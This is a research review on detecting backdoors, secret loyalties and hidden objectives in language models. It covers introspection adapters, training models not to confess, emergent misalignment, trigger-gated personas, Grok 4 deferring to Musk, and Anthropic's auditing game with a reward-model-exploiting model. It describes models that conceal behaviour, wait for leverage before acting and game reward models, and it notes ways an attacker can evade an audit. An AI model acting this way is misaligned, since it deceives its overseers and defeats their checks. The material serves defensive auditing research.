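| Adds French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Formats answers as computer commands after a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Gives harmful advice when the subject is related to the sea | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism and imperial history | 0.33 |
| Gives false answers to direct questions | 0.08 |
| Turns word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation | near 0 |
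| Answers entirely in French after a rare string | 0.00 |

The results are hard to predict from the behaviours themselves, since the adapter always detected one habit of using French and never detected the other. Changing the fine-tuning settings used to teach a model to add French phrases also lowered the adapter's success rate from 1.00 to 0.10. The suspect was smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model in the main tests by Shenoy and colleagues, who found that adapters work better on larger models, so these results may understate how well an adapter would work on a larger suspect.

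How the adapter fails is more troubling for an auditor than the low rates. In the two cases at the bottom of the table, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. If the adapter gave no answer when it detected nothing, it would only be unhelpful, but its wrong answers sound the same as its right ones. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that their adapter often described behaviours from its training set when applied to the original model, which had no implanted behaviour.

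Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each suspect, using the suspect's own fine-tuning data. They first compute

v = average activations on the training prompts − average activations on neutral prompts,

which should capture what the model does differently on the task it was trained for. They then train the adapter so that the model's activations move towards v while it answers general questions about itself. The idea is to keep the learned behaviour active at a moment when it normally wouldn't be. Left unchecked, this can make the model perform the behaviour, for example by replying in French, so another part of the training rewards activations typical of describing a behaviour in plain English.

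The success rate averaged 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the general adapter, and no model scored below 0.10. Confident false reports fell from 59% of answers to 29%. The method also does more than repeat the training data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to successive stages of one model's training, the success rate stayed at or below 0.08 until the model had largely learned its backdoor, then rose above 0.50, although the data was the same throughout. Another model, trained only on false answers to trivia questions, reported a general tendency to say untrue things. This was more informative than a list of the trivia would have been, because the model did give false answers more widely.

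The method needs the training data, which is a serious restriction. The auditor may not have the data, and even if they do, a few poisoned examples could have little effect on the average. In most of these models, at least 30% of the examples showed the hidden behaviour, and the method used no more than 500 of them to compute v. If an attacker had poisoned 250 examples out of 100,000, a random sample of 500 would contain about one, and v would almost entirely reflect the legitimate data.

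Both kinds of adapter also tend to produce false triggers. A model that switches to French after a rare string might correctly report that it answers in French, but wrongly add that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish. An auditor should therefore treat the reported behaviour and the reported condition as separate claims. Even so, an auditor with the training data could in principle use an adapter to identify the behaviour and then apply the reinforcement learning method of Shen and colleagues, which requires a known behaviour and rewards the model for guessing the trigger.

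### Training a model not to report

Attackers can make a model less likely to reveal its hidden behaviour when questioned. In *AuditBench*, training models not to confess sharply reduced confessions, even on questions that weren't used in the training.

Training a model not to confess a behaviour doesn't necessarily remove the information. Shenoy and colleagues tested two *AuditBench* behaviours that the models never confessed, whether asked directly or given prompts designed to extract a confession. With an introspection adapter attached, 22% and 26% of answers described the behaviour correctly. These rates fell to 8% and 10% when the researchers built the adapter from a model that already had the behaviour. An auditor would face this harder case if the attacker had poisoned pre-training or an earlier version of the model. Self-report still gave some signal there, unlike a comparison with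 a poisoned reference model.

These models had learned to withstand questions but had not learned to withstand adapters. Kutsyk and Zieliński made an adapter fail by changing the fine-tuning settings, without trying to evade it, which suggests that an attacker who did try might defeat one without much effort.

If a model's reports about its own behaviour come from stored facts, an attacker could change those facts without changing the behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, discusses a carefully controlled experiment in which researchers gave models random preferences, such as how heavily to weigh each feature of a product, and then asked about them. The weights the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with those that drove their choices, and training on accurate reports raised it to about 0.75. Even so, the models may have been retrieving a stored fact about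 their preferences instead of observing how they decide.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) shows that training can separate how a model makes a decision from how it reports it. The paper compares models trained to report their decisions faithfully with models trained to report them unfaithfully. In the faithful models, deciding and reporting relied on similar internal processing, but in the unfaithful ones, the decision depended most on layer 49 and the report on layer 38. An auditor could use this difference to spot an unfaithful model without trusting its reports. But this test requires prompts on which the model makes the relevant decision, and an auditor looking for a backdoor has no prompts that contain the trigger.

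Developers could also train a model to report accurately from the start. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to a 27-billion-parameter model and trained the observer to answer questions about what the model had done or would do. In tests on misconduct such as cheating and lying under pressure, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907 (guessing would score 0.5). Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the model's weights gives the observer information that outside models lack.

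The researchers did not test the observer on models with implanted hidden objectives, and most of its success came from conversations in which the misconduct had already happened. They also advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model could learn to evade the observer. An insider with access to both the model and the observer could deliberately train the model to do so.

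## Side effects on character and behaviour outside the trigger

A model that can't describe its hidden behaviour may still act a little oddly when the trigger is absent, which would make premise 2 false. Since early 2025, several experiments have found that training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

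The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even a 6% rate would make an auditor's job easy, since asking about 50 ordinary questions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

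Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this broad change in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. The change also tended to come late in training. By the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. So a model can learn a narrow bad behaviour without a change in its general character.

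### Why a narrow behaviour can change a model's character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect.

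Their explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. If every fine-tuning example shows an assistant slipping flaws into code, training can fit the examples by teaching the model a rule about code, or by making it talk more like someone who would do such a thing. The second change also makes the model more likely to say other things that such a person would say.

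A control experiment by Betley's team supports this explanation. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a class on security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad misconduct did not appear. With these requests, the same code no longer suggested a malicious assistant.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. Among the features that had become more active after fine-tuning, they found one that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

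Persona vectors are a simpler way to measure a change in character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues found them in 2025 for three traits: evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). They prompted a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and compared the activations:

v = average activations showing the trait − average activations suppressing it.

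If δ is the suspect's average shift in activations from a reference model, as in the Activation Difference Lens, and v is the persona vector for a trait, then δ·v/‖v‖ measures how far the suspect has moved towards that trait. Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors could predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors change most in early pre-training, which fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out a character the model has already learned.

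An auditor can measure these shifts without knowing the trigger, and they may appear before the model's answers change. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still gave no misaligned answers on their test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the bad examples had no trigger. A list of general traits may also lack one that corresponds to loyalty to one politician.

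### When the change stays behind the trigger

Betley's team also trained a backdoored version, which wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. The broad misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so an auditor who didn't have the trigger would not have seen that the model's character had changed.

Models can learn this separation without seeing examples of good behaviour. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful examples, each containing a trigger. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and at most 1% of the time without it. Rephrased triggers also worked, so an auditor would have needed to know only the trigger's meaning, not its exact wording.

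A small amount of data can train a model to adopt an entire persona only when a trigger is present. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described "weird generalization", in which a model generalises broadly from a few narrow examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the experiments. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for the same unusual answer format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The resulting model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question asked for the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned.

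The Hitler model is good evidence for the persona explanation, since its behaviour went far beyond the facts in the data. It also suggests that auditors can't rely on a large change in character showing everywhere.

#### Repairs that hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues found that developers can create this kind of conditional behaviour by accident. They tested common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, then asked the models questions with and without cues from the bad training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for GPT-4o in the first three rows and for GPT-4.1 in the last.

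| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with cues from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
| Helpful chat mixed with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

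In the control experiment described above, the teaching context prevented misconduct on ordinary questions, but the last row shows that some of it came back when the question itself mentioned a class.

The model trained on fish recipes also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. An auditor using ordinary questions and a standard truthfulness test would have found nothing wrong with it. In a real attack, the poisoned data is usually mixed with a lot of good data, so premise 2 may become nearly true without any special effort by the attacker.

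However, these triggers are broad themes, which makes them easier to find than passwords. If 8.7% of the recipe model's answers show the behaviour, an auditor who asks roughly 35 questions about a boring fishing trip would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The auditor would need about 730 answers to have the same chance with the model retrained on helpful chat, even with the right coding cue. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone who hasn't seen the bad training data would guess the right cues.

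Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn it as part of its general character. In a test on the Hitler data, the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the auditor used the special answer format but gave no system prompt. With that instruction in the prompt, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, and they also did so at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An auditor might therefore set off such a behaviour with a prompt that only resembles the trigger, although it would be hard to predict which prompt would work.

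### Spillover to similar cases

A hidden behaviour can also appear in situations close to its trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained their loyal models partly on contrasting examples, in which the model refused because the user held no extreme views or supported a different politician. They then trained another 7-billion-parameter model without these examples.

| Result | With contrasting examples | Without them |
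|---|---|---|
| Acts on the loyalty when it should | 69.5% | 77% |
| Behaves normally when the user's views aren't extreme | 98.5% | 78% |
| Behaves normally when the user supports a different politician | 100% | 81% |

The spillover mostly involved politicians similar to the principal, which suggests that the model had learned loyalty to a type of politician. The measured misconduct rate for other politicians, 19 in 100, is probably too high because the AI judge flagged some innocent answers. Lamerton and Roger estimate the true rate at about 13 in 100.

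Spillover gives an auditor more ways to find the behaviour, since testing the model on a similar politician might now reveal it. But this model's predictions on ordinary conversations still barely differed from the original model's, and the fixed audit questions revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the principal.

Saxena's models misbehaved only when the trigger was present, even without contrasting examples. This may differ from Lamerton and Roger's result because Saxena's tests removed the trigger completely, while Lamerton and Roger used conversations that closely resembled the trigger condition. Both results are consistent with leakage that is strong in conversations that resemble the trigger condition and weak elsewhere.

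Leakage can also shrink during training. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple fixed-phrase backdoor for comparison. At one stage, it produced its payload on up to 21% of inputs without the trigger, but this fell to 1% by the end of training.

### Oddities in simple backdoored models

To look for side effects, Hughes and colleagues compared each model in their large collection of backdoored models with a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Scores on three tests of reasoning and common sense hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors that switched off refusals tended to lower the score, and those that made the model's tone negative tended to raise it.

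The models also became easier to jailbreak. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, adding a typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Even with no added token, the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models with the strongest backdoors of this kind complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively. A developer who ran a standard safety test would probably refuse to release either model.

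Hughes and colleagues tried to remove such side effects by training models to match a clean one on ordinary inputs, but this often damaged the backdoor. Backdoors meant to stop the model refusing worked on only about 9% of triggered requests, compared with about 39% for similar models trained without this constraint. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the constraint also roughly halved scores on some general tests. Backdoors that changed the model's tone held up better, working about 68% of the time in the smaller models. Reducing side effects can therefore weaken the backdoor or the model's general abilities, but how much depends on the behaviour the attacker is hiding.

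In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that something about these models is "weird" but hard to recover the trigger consistently. Their searches support the claim about the trigger well. The weirdness is easy to detect with the clean models for comparison, but the auditor they describe has no reference model. That auditor would see only one TruthfulQA score, and honest models also differ in their scores. Widespread jailbreaks are easier to recognise without a reference, because a properly trained model should refuse most harmful requests.

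The researchers also describe their attacks as naive. A more careful attacker might leave fewer signs, as the recipe model's unchanged TruthfulQA score suggests.

### Suspicion and false alarms

A strange test score can justify suspicion without identifying the trigger or the payload. Suspicion may be enough for a company that can pick another model, but a developer that has spent heavily on its own model needs more evidence before discarding it, and an investigation of an employee needs even more.

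How much suspicion is justified depends on how often honest models show the same oddity. If π is the share of models that someone has tampered with, t the share of those that a test flags, and f the share of honest models that it flags, then the probability that a flagged model is a tampered one is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a test flags 90% of backdoored models. If the test also flags 5% of clean models, only about 2% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If it flags 0.1% of clean models, the figure rises to 47%.

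Fine-tuning without a hidden behaviour also produces some of the same side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein found some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, and they cite another team's finding that harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. They therefore count a model as emergently misaligned only if it does significantly worse than a version trained on secure code.

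Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes scored moderately or highly for misalignment after training on text and code written by people, including harmless material. One model was trained on ordinary Python functions, and a grader marked 2% of its answers as misaligned. When a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, the model suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning. Many of the misaligned answers were nearly incoherent. When the researchers excluded models that often produced nonsense, misalignment fell below 1% for every dataset.

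The toxic persona feature was not very active in the models trained on human data, so it may give fewer false alarms than a grader reading answers. But its activity rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. An auditor relying on the feature would have correctly detected a fault in that model but been wrong to infer an attacker. Emergent misalignment doesn't show that there was an attacker either, because careless use of bad training data can cause it as easily as sabotage can.

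The studies of backdoored models don't establish how large f is. Hughes and colleagues measured shifts against a baseline of clean fine-tunes, so their results don't show how much honest fine-tunes differ from one another. An auditor who has the original model can estimate f by making several honest fine-tunes of it for the suspect's stated purpose and running the same tests on them, much as Khilar did when comparing weights. Without the original, the auditor has to rely on faults that are rare in any honest model, such as complying with half of all harmful requests once almost any token is added.

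## Whether a coherent agenda leaves more to find than a simple backdoor

Most of the traces described so far come from models with one fixed response or one narrow subject. An attacker who wants a model to serve somebody's interests has to instil a goal. Premise 1 holds for triggers, which are easy to choose, but goals may be hard to instil. If they are, and if a goal also affects more of what a model does, the most dangerous implants could be easier to find than the simplest ones.

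### Breadth of activation and breadth of action

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from a single password to every conversation, where the model judges whether there is an opportunity to act. Action breadth runs from one response fixed in advance to anything the model judges useful to its principal.

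Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" backdoor is narrow in both activation and action. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted is somewhat broader in both, since many different messages can show that a user is an extremist supporter of the politician, and the model can encourage that user in many ways. An always-active loyalty is broad in both. A goal that needs a password has narrow activation but broad action.

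Researchers have so far mostly built models with narrow loyalties, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broader ones. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports a small step in that direction, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a wider range of loyal actions. Fixed black-box tests still revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the principal. When the auditor did, 19% of tests revealed the loyalty, compared with 10% for the narrower model.

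### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

The clearest case of a deployed model giving one person's views special weight is Grok 4, and there is no evidence that anyone planted the behaviour. In July 2025 a technology blogger asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). The model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

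Small changes in wording affected the model's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, the model ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides' arguments. In tests by the news agency AFP, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok looked up Musk's posts when asked whether to colonise Mars, but in most cases it didn't cite him.

The system prompt, which the model readily repeated, didn't mention Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so often turned to Musk's views when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation, quoted in Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The company changed the system prompt and, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), also said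 it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

Users noticed this within about a day of the launch, because ordinary political questions triggered it and the searches appeared on screen. A model that relied on what it had already learned about Musk's views, and showed no reasoning, would have been much harder to catch. Asking the model would not have helped either. Grok told AFP that it had no instructions to consult Musk, which was apparently true, but an auditor could easily have taken this to mean that it didn't consult him.

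The case also suggests that a model may need very little training to favour one person's views. If xAI's explanation is right, ordinary knowledge of who made the model was enough.

### What a goal costs to instil

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that an agenda should have a larger footprint than a backdoor, partly because instilling it should take more training data. A loyal model has to pursue someone's interests in situations that its training examples never covered.

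The best evidence for this comes from Lamerton and Roger, who also planted a simple backdoor using the same training method and 7-billion-parameter model as for the loyalty. The backdoor made the model declare its love for the politician when a message contained a certain sentence about a sunset. Its success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations, roughly 67 times as many, to reach about 70%.

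Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behaviour. Their comparison rules out the training method as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving the model a goal. The loyal model also had to recognise a kind of user instead of a fixed sentence, refuse in similar situations, and encourage violent acts that its earlier safety training discouraged. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

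A commenter on the post about loyalty and backdoors objects that a model has already learned most of what it needs. A model prompted to work secretly for the Chinese Communist Party would need no further training to work out what the party wants or how a covert supporter would behave. Models have also read a great deal by and about advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees. On this view, an attacker only has to link a familiar kind of character to a cue, as Betley and colleagues did when they gave a model a Hitler persona using 90 harmless-looking details that matched his biography.

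The post's author accepts that the knowledge is already there, but replies that a lasting disposition to act on it is harder to instil. Imitating a famous person when a cue appears is much simpler than planning on someone's behalf while avoiding detection. Lamerton and Roger's result gives some support to the author's view, because their models were presumably familiar with a well-known politician too. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached the same 70% as the smallest on the same data, so the results show no sign that bigger models within this range pick up the loyalty more easily. But the experiment used one training recipe, and Lamerton and Roger didn't try to find the minimum amount of data needed.

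Even 60,000 examples may not be much of an obstacle. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of their largest model. If a loyalty needed 60,000 documents of the same length, they would still make up only about 0.04%. An outsider would find it far harder to slip in that many than 250, but an insider could generate them with another language model. According to the post, an insider who could tamper with the written principles used in training might also need much less data. Premise 1 is therefore weaker for a goal than for a fixed response, mainly when the attacker is an outsider.

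More training helps the auditor only if it leaves more evidence. An auditor who can search the training data has more examples to find, but one who sees only outputs may gain nothing, since the loyal models' predictions on ordinary conversations barely changed. Lamerton and Roger used no white-box methods, so it is unclear whether the loyalty left a larger trace in the weights or activations than the sunset backdoor did.

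### Traces of a principal

A loyal model must in some form represent its principal separately from other people and organisations, and give that principal's interests special weight. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a foothold for defenders. An auditor could look inside the model for an entity with unusual influence over its decisions, or present the same dispute many times with different parties and see whom the model favours.

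Every capable model has internal representations of thousands of powerful people and organisations, so loyalty to one of them may be hard to tell from ordinary knowledge of it, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* acknowledges. The paper also says that a narrow loyalty resting on a direct association with a trigger may leave less to detect. Comparing the suspect model with a reference model could help, because both would have a representation of the principal but only the suspect would give it special weight. Nobody has yet shown that existing tools can isolate that difference.

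Counting how often a model favours a particular company runs into a similar problem. Suppose an auditor sets up matched disputes in which an unbiased model would side with the company half the time. If a loyal model does so 60% of the time, about 200 disputes give an 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it does so 52% of the time, the auditor needs about 4,900. Both numbers are feasible, but they are correct only if an unbiased model would side with the company exactly 50% of the time.

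Real models depart from that baseline without any known attacker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how models respond to news stories about their makers' controversies. A score of 1 means a model always responds favourably about its own company and always unfavourably about others, and −1 means the reverse. xAI's models scored 0.15. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a post that sometimes tagged an AI company and asked how likely language models are to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged its maker, Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google, and the estimates of two GPT models did not change when it tagged OpenAI.

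Which company a model favours can also change with the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched their temporarily assigned identity. So a preference for one company is weak evidence of a planted loyalty unless it is clearly larger, or more consistent across prompts, than in comparable honest models. This problem is worst when the suspected principal is the model's own developer, because ordinary self-preference is always a possible explanation.

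### Deliberation and opportunities

An always-active agenda also requires the model to assess, potentially on every input, whether it has an opportunity to act and whether acting is worth the risk. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this deliberation may leave traces even when the model does not act. For example, the model might assign an unusually high probability to a response that would help its principal but output a different one, or its activations might represent the risk of getting caught.

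If this is right, the auditor's search becomes far easier. If the deliberation takes place in every conversation, p and r both equal 1 in the earlier formula for the number of tests, 3/(prd). That leaves 3/d, where d is the chance that the auditor recognises the deliberation. A detector that detected it in only one conversation in 1,000 would need about 3,000 conversations, on any subject. To be useful, it would also need a false-alarm rate well below one in 1,000.

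No such detector exists yet, and the post calls these methods somewhat aspirational. It also says that the line between reasoning about a goal and following a learned association is blurred. A model might respond to its principal's name through a learned association, without separately weighing the risk, and the auditor would have no deliberation to detect.

A broad agenda also gives people more chances to see it in action. An always-active loyalty operates in front of ordinary users, while a backdoor with a rare password may never operate in front of anyone but the attacker. One especially predictable chance comes when the model can influence later models, because the loyalty will last only if the model passes it on by interfering with their training data, their weights or the instructions that shape them. An auditor could give the model access to a simulated training system and see whether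 it tries to do this.

### Ways an agenda can stay hidden

A model that can judge how to act can also judge when not to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that the best strategy for a secretly loyal model would usually be to behave well for a long time, then act once it has enough leverage to secure its principal's position. An auditor who tested the model before then would find no misconduct, even in a well-designed scenario, if the model recognised the test or judged the stakes too low. Only white-box methods could then expose the loyalty, unless the model revealed it in conversation.

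When the model does act, its choices may pass for ordinary judgement, since honest models also write biased summaries or give a rival a slightly worse plan. This resemblance lowers d, while the greater number of opportunities to act raises p. A broader agenda therefore isn't automatically easier to detect from outputs.

An attacker can also put the whole agenda behind a password. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* accepts that the model may show no sign of deliberation until the password appears. The model also won't act on the agenda in front of ordinary users. The agenda still requires extra training, but that may not help an auditor who lacks the training data. Such an agenda could be as hard to find as a simple backdoor and do far more damage.

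The attacker's main technical risk is that the model learns the wrong goal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's position on a few subjects but gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. The post finds little evidence that this risk is a serious obstacle, citing Lamerton and Roger's models and Phantom Transfer, which passes on a preference through innocent-looking data. Lamerton and Roger's main models support this view, but the version they trained without contrasting examples also acted for similar politicians, so accurate targeting took deliberate effort even for a narrow loyalty.

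The same post argues that an attacker who plants a loyalty before the end of training must also instill a disposition to resist having that loyalty trained away. This second disposition would give the auditor something else to look for, but it may not always be necessary, because the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survived safety training without any planning by the model.

### Anthropic's auditing game

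The best test so far of whether auditors can find a coherent objective is the 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. The model's objective was to please reward models, rather than to serve any person. Reward models are programs that developers use during training to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. If it had learned only to exploit those 47, it should have ignored the other five.

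Instead, it began to exploit those five as well. It also exploited new errors that it read about in a prompt. In one test, one of several news articles in the prompt reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing code blocks, and the model then put an unnecessary code block in its answer to a question about solar panels. It was less likely to change its behaviour when the articles described the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't simply following any suggestion. This is strong evidence of a single objective behind the separate behaviours.

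Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, to the errors of reward models, and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. The times in the table are how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours | Result |
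|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Found the objective |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | More than 14 | More than 70 | Failed |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features became active. One of these features was also active on training documents about the errors of reward models, and those documents explained the model's hidden behaviour.

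Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. The team found a feature that was active during these sudden changes of subject, then examined similar features. One led the team to 44 of the roughly 70,000 training examples, in which the researchers had accidentally left the label of a hidden scratchpad. Team 2 used this label to write the beginnings of answers for the model to complete, which exposed more odd behaviours. When the team put the behaviours it had found into a single prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward models.

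Team 3 had the model's weights but studied the model only through its outputs. It collected hundreds of completions of a scratchpad in which the model was supposedly reminding itself what not to mention. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the invented source of the 52 errors. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the same documents another way. It had noticed two made-up people in the data, and a search for one of their names turned up an incriminating document. This depended on a quirk in how the researchers had generated the documents, so it probably wouldn't work in a real audit.

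Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. The team never found the cause, and it identified fewer than 15% of the 52 behaviours. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to show each odd behaviour separately.

#### Coherence or access

All three successful teams relied on the training data. Roughly 450 of the 4.5 million documents they received discussed the invented errors and stated the key facts outright, though a real attacker's data might contain no such explanation. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search by meaning, with Team 1's sentence as the query, located such documents as well as the sparse autoencoder did.

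Coherence did help the auditors. The behaviours appeared in ordinary conversations without any trigger, so even Team 4 could see that the model was strange. Because the behaviours had a common cause, auditors who noticed a few could find the rest by asking the model what it had learned about reward models or by searching the data. In a model with 52 unrelated backdoors, finding one would reveal little about the others.

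A coherent objective sometimes helped white-box auditors where a text search failed. In Anthropic's example, the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text turns up only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models. By switching these on and off, the researchers confirmed that the features had caused the model to add the chocolate. The objective was therefore detectable inside the model while it acted, although the researchers knew what they were looking for when they ran this test.

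Team 4 seems to have failed because it had less access to the model, since it faced the same coherent objective as the other teams and spent at least twice as many researcher-hours as any of them. Black-box auditing might still have worked, because Team 3 obtained the main clues from outputs alone, and the model would describe the invented study when asked about it directly. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of only four. To separate the effect of access from that of a coherent objective, researchers would need to give equally skilled teams the same access to two models, one with a coherent objective and one with a simple backdoor.

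The game was also easier in one important way than searching for a secret loyalty that a model hides until a good moment to act, because this model often behaved oddly in ordinary conversations and had no reason to wait.

### Which traces to expect

| Kind of implant | Traces an auditor might find | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger and fixed response | A memorised trigger, reactions to similar inputs, marks in the weights | Many experiments, mostly on small models with a large share of poisoned data |
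| Narrow loyalty | Many more training examples, and favours to similar principals if the targeting is poor | One main study, by Lamerton and Roger, with black-box audits only |
| Agenda behind a password | Many more training examples, but perhaps no deliberation or disloyal acts until the password appears | Mostly argument, with some support from triggered personas |
| Always-active agenda that acts often | Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, with a common cause inside the model | One auditing game, in which the successful teams had the training data |
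| Always-active agenda that waits | Special treatment of the principal in the activations, and deliberation without action | Argument only |

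## Whether auditors gain as much from better models as hiders do

The four human teams in Anthropic's auditing game spent between 1.5 and more than 70 researcher-hours on a single model. AI agents can repeat that work as often as an auditor can pay for it, and they should get better at it as models improve. But a more capable target model may also be better at recognising an audit, keeping a secret and judging when to act, so it isn't obvious whether auditors or hiders gain more.

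### AI agents as auditors

In July 2025 Anthropic described three auditing agents. One investigates a model freely, using conversation, searches of the training data and tools for reading activations. On the model from the human auditing game, it succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

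Three of the four human teams had solved the same game, so these agents were weaker than expert teams, though much easier to copy. Running many copies raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, but it should have risen further, since just four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the copies tended to miss the same things or the pooling step didn't always recognise a correct finding. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may overstate the agent's ability.

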